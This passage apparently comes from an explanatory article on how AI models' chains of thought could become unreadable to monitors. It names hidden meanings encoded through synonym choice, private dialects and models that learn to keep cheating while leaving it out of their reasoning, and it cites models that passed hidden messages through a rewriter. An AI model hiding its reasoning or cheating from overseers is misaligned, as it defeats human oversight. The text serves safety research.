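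Schulz describes three ways a monitor can miss reasoning in a chain of thought. The model's language may drift until it resembles a private dialect, and OpenAI's o3 already used some words in ways that readers found hard to interpret. The model may hide a second meaning in text that looks normal, for instance by choosing between synonyms. Or it may reason with concepts that people don't have, so reading it would be like reading advanced mathematics without the training.

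Several ordinary pressures push in these directions. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and usually gives no credit for clear reasoning. Long chains of thought cost money, so developers have a reason to reward short ones, and a model may develop a shorthand in response. Training a model only on its final answers can also change its reasoning. If a developer penalizes any mention of cheating in the answer, the model may keep cheating but stop mentioning it in its reasoning too.

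Monitoring can create this pressure too. If a developer trains a model to satisfy a monitor, the model may learn to keep suspicious reasoning out of the text. Even without such training, developers will tend to fix the problems the monitor finds and leave those it misses, so the remaining misbehavior becomes harder to see over several generations of models.

When Schulz wrote, researchers had not found models encoding their reasoning to any significant degree unless someone had trained or told them to. Pressure on length could explain Astra's shorter and less explicit chains of thought, which are not clear evidence of such encoding. OpenAI has not said how much of the change came from training.

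One countermeasure is to have a second model, which doesn't learn during training, rewrite the chain of thought before the first model continues from it. A rewriter that couldn't understand a private dialect would not preserve it, and the change of wording might break a code based on synonyms. But Schulz cites an experiment in which two models trained against such a rewriter still passed hidden messages through it. He suggests training without the rewriter and adding it only when the model is in use. If performance stays the same, the model was probably not relying on anything the rewriter removed.
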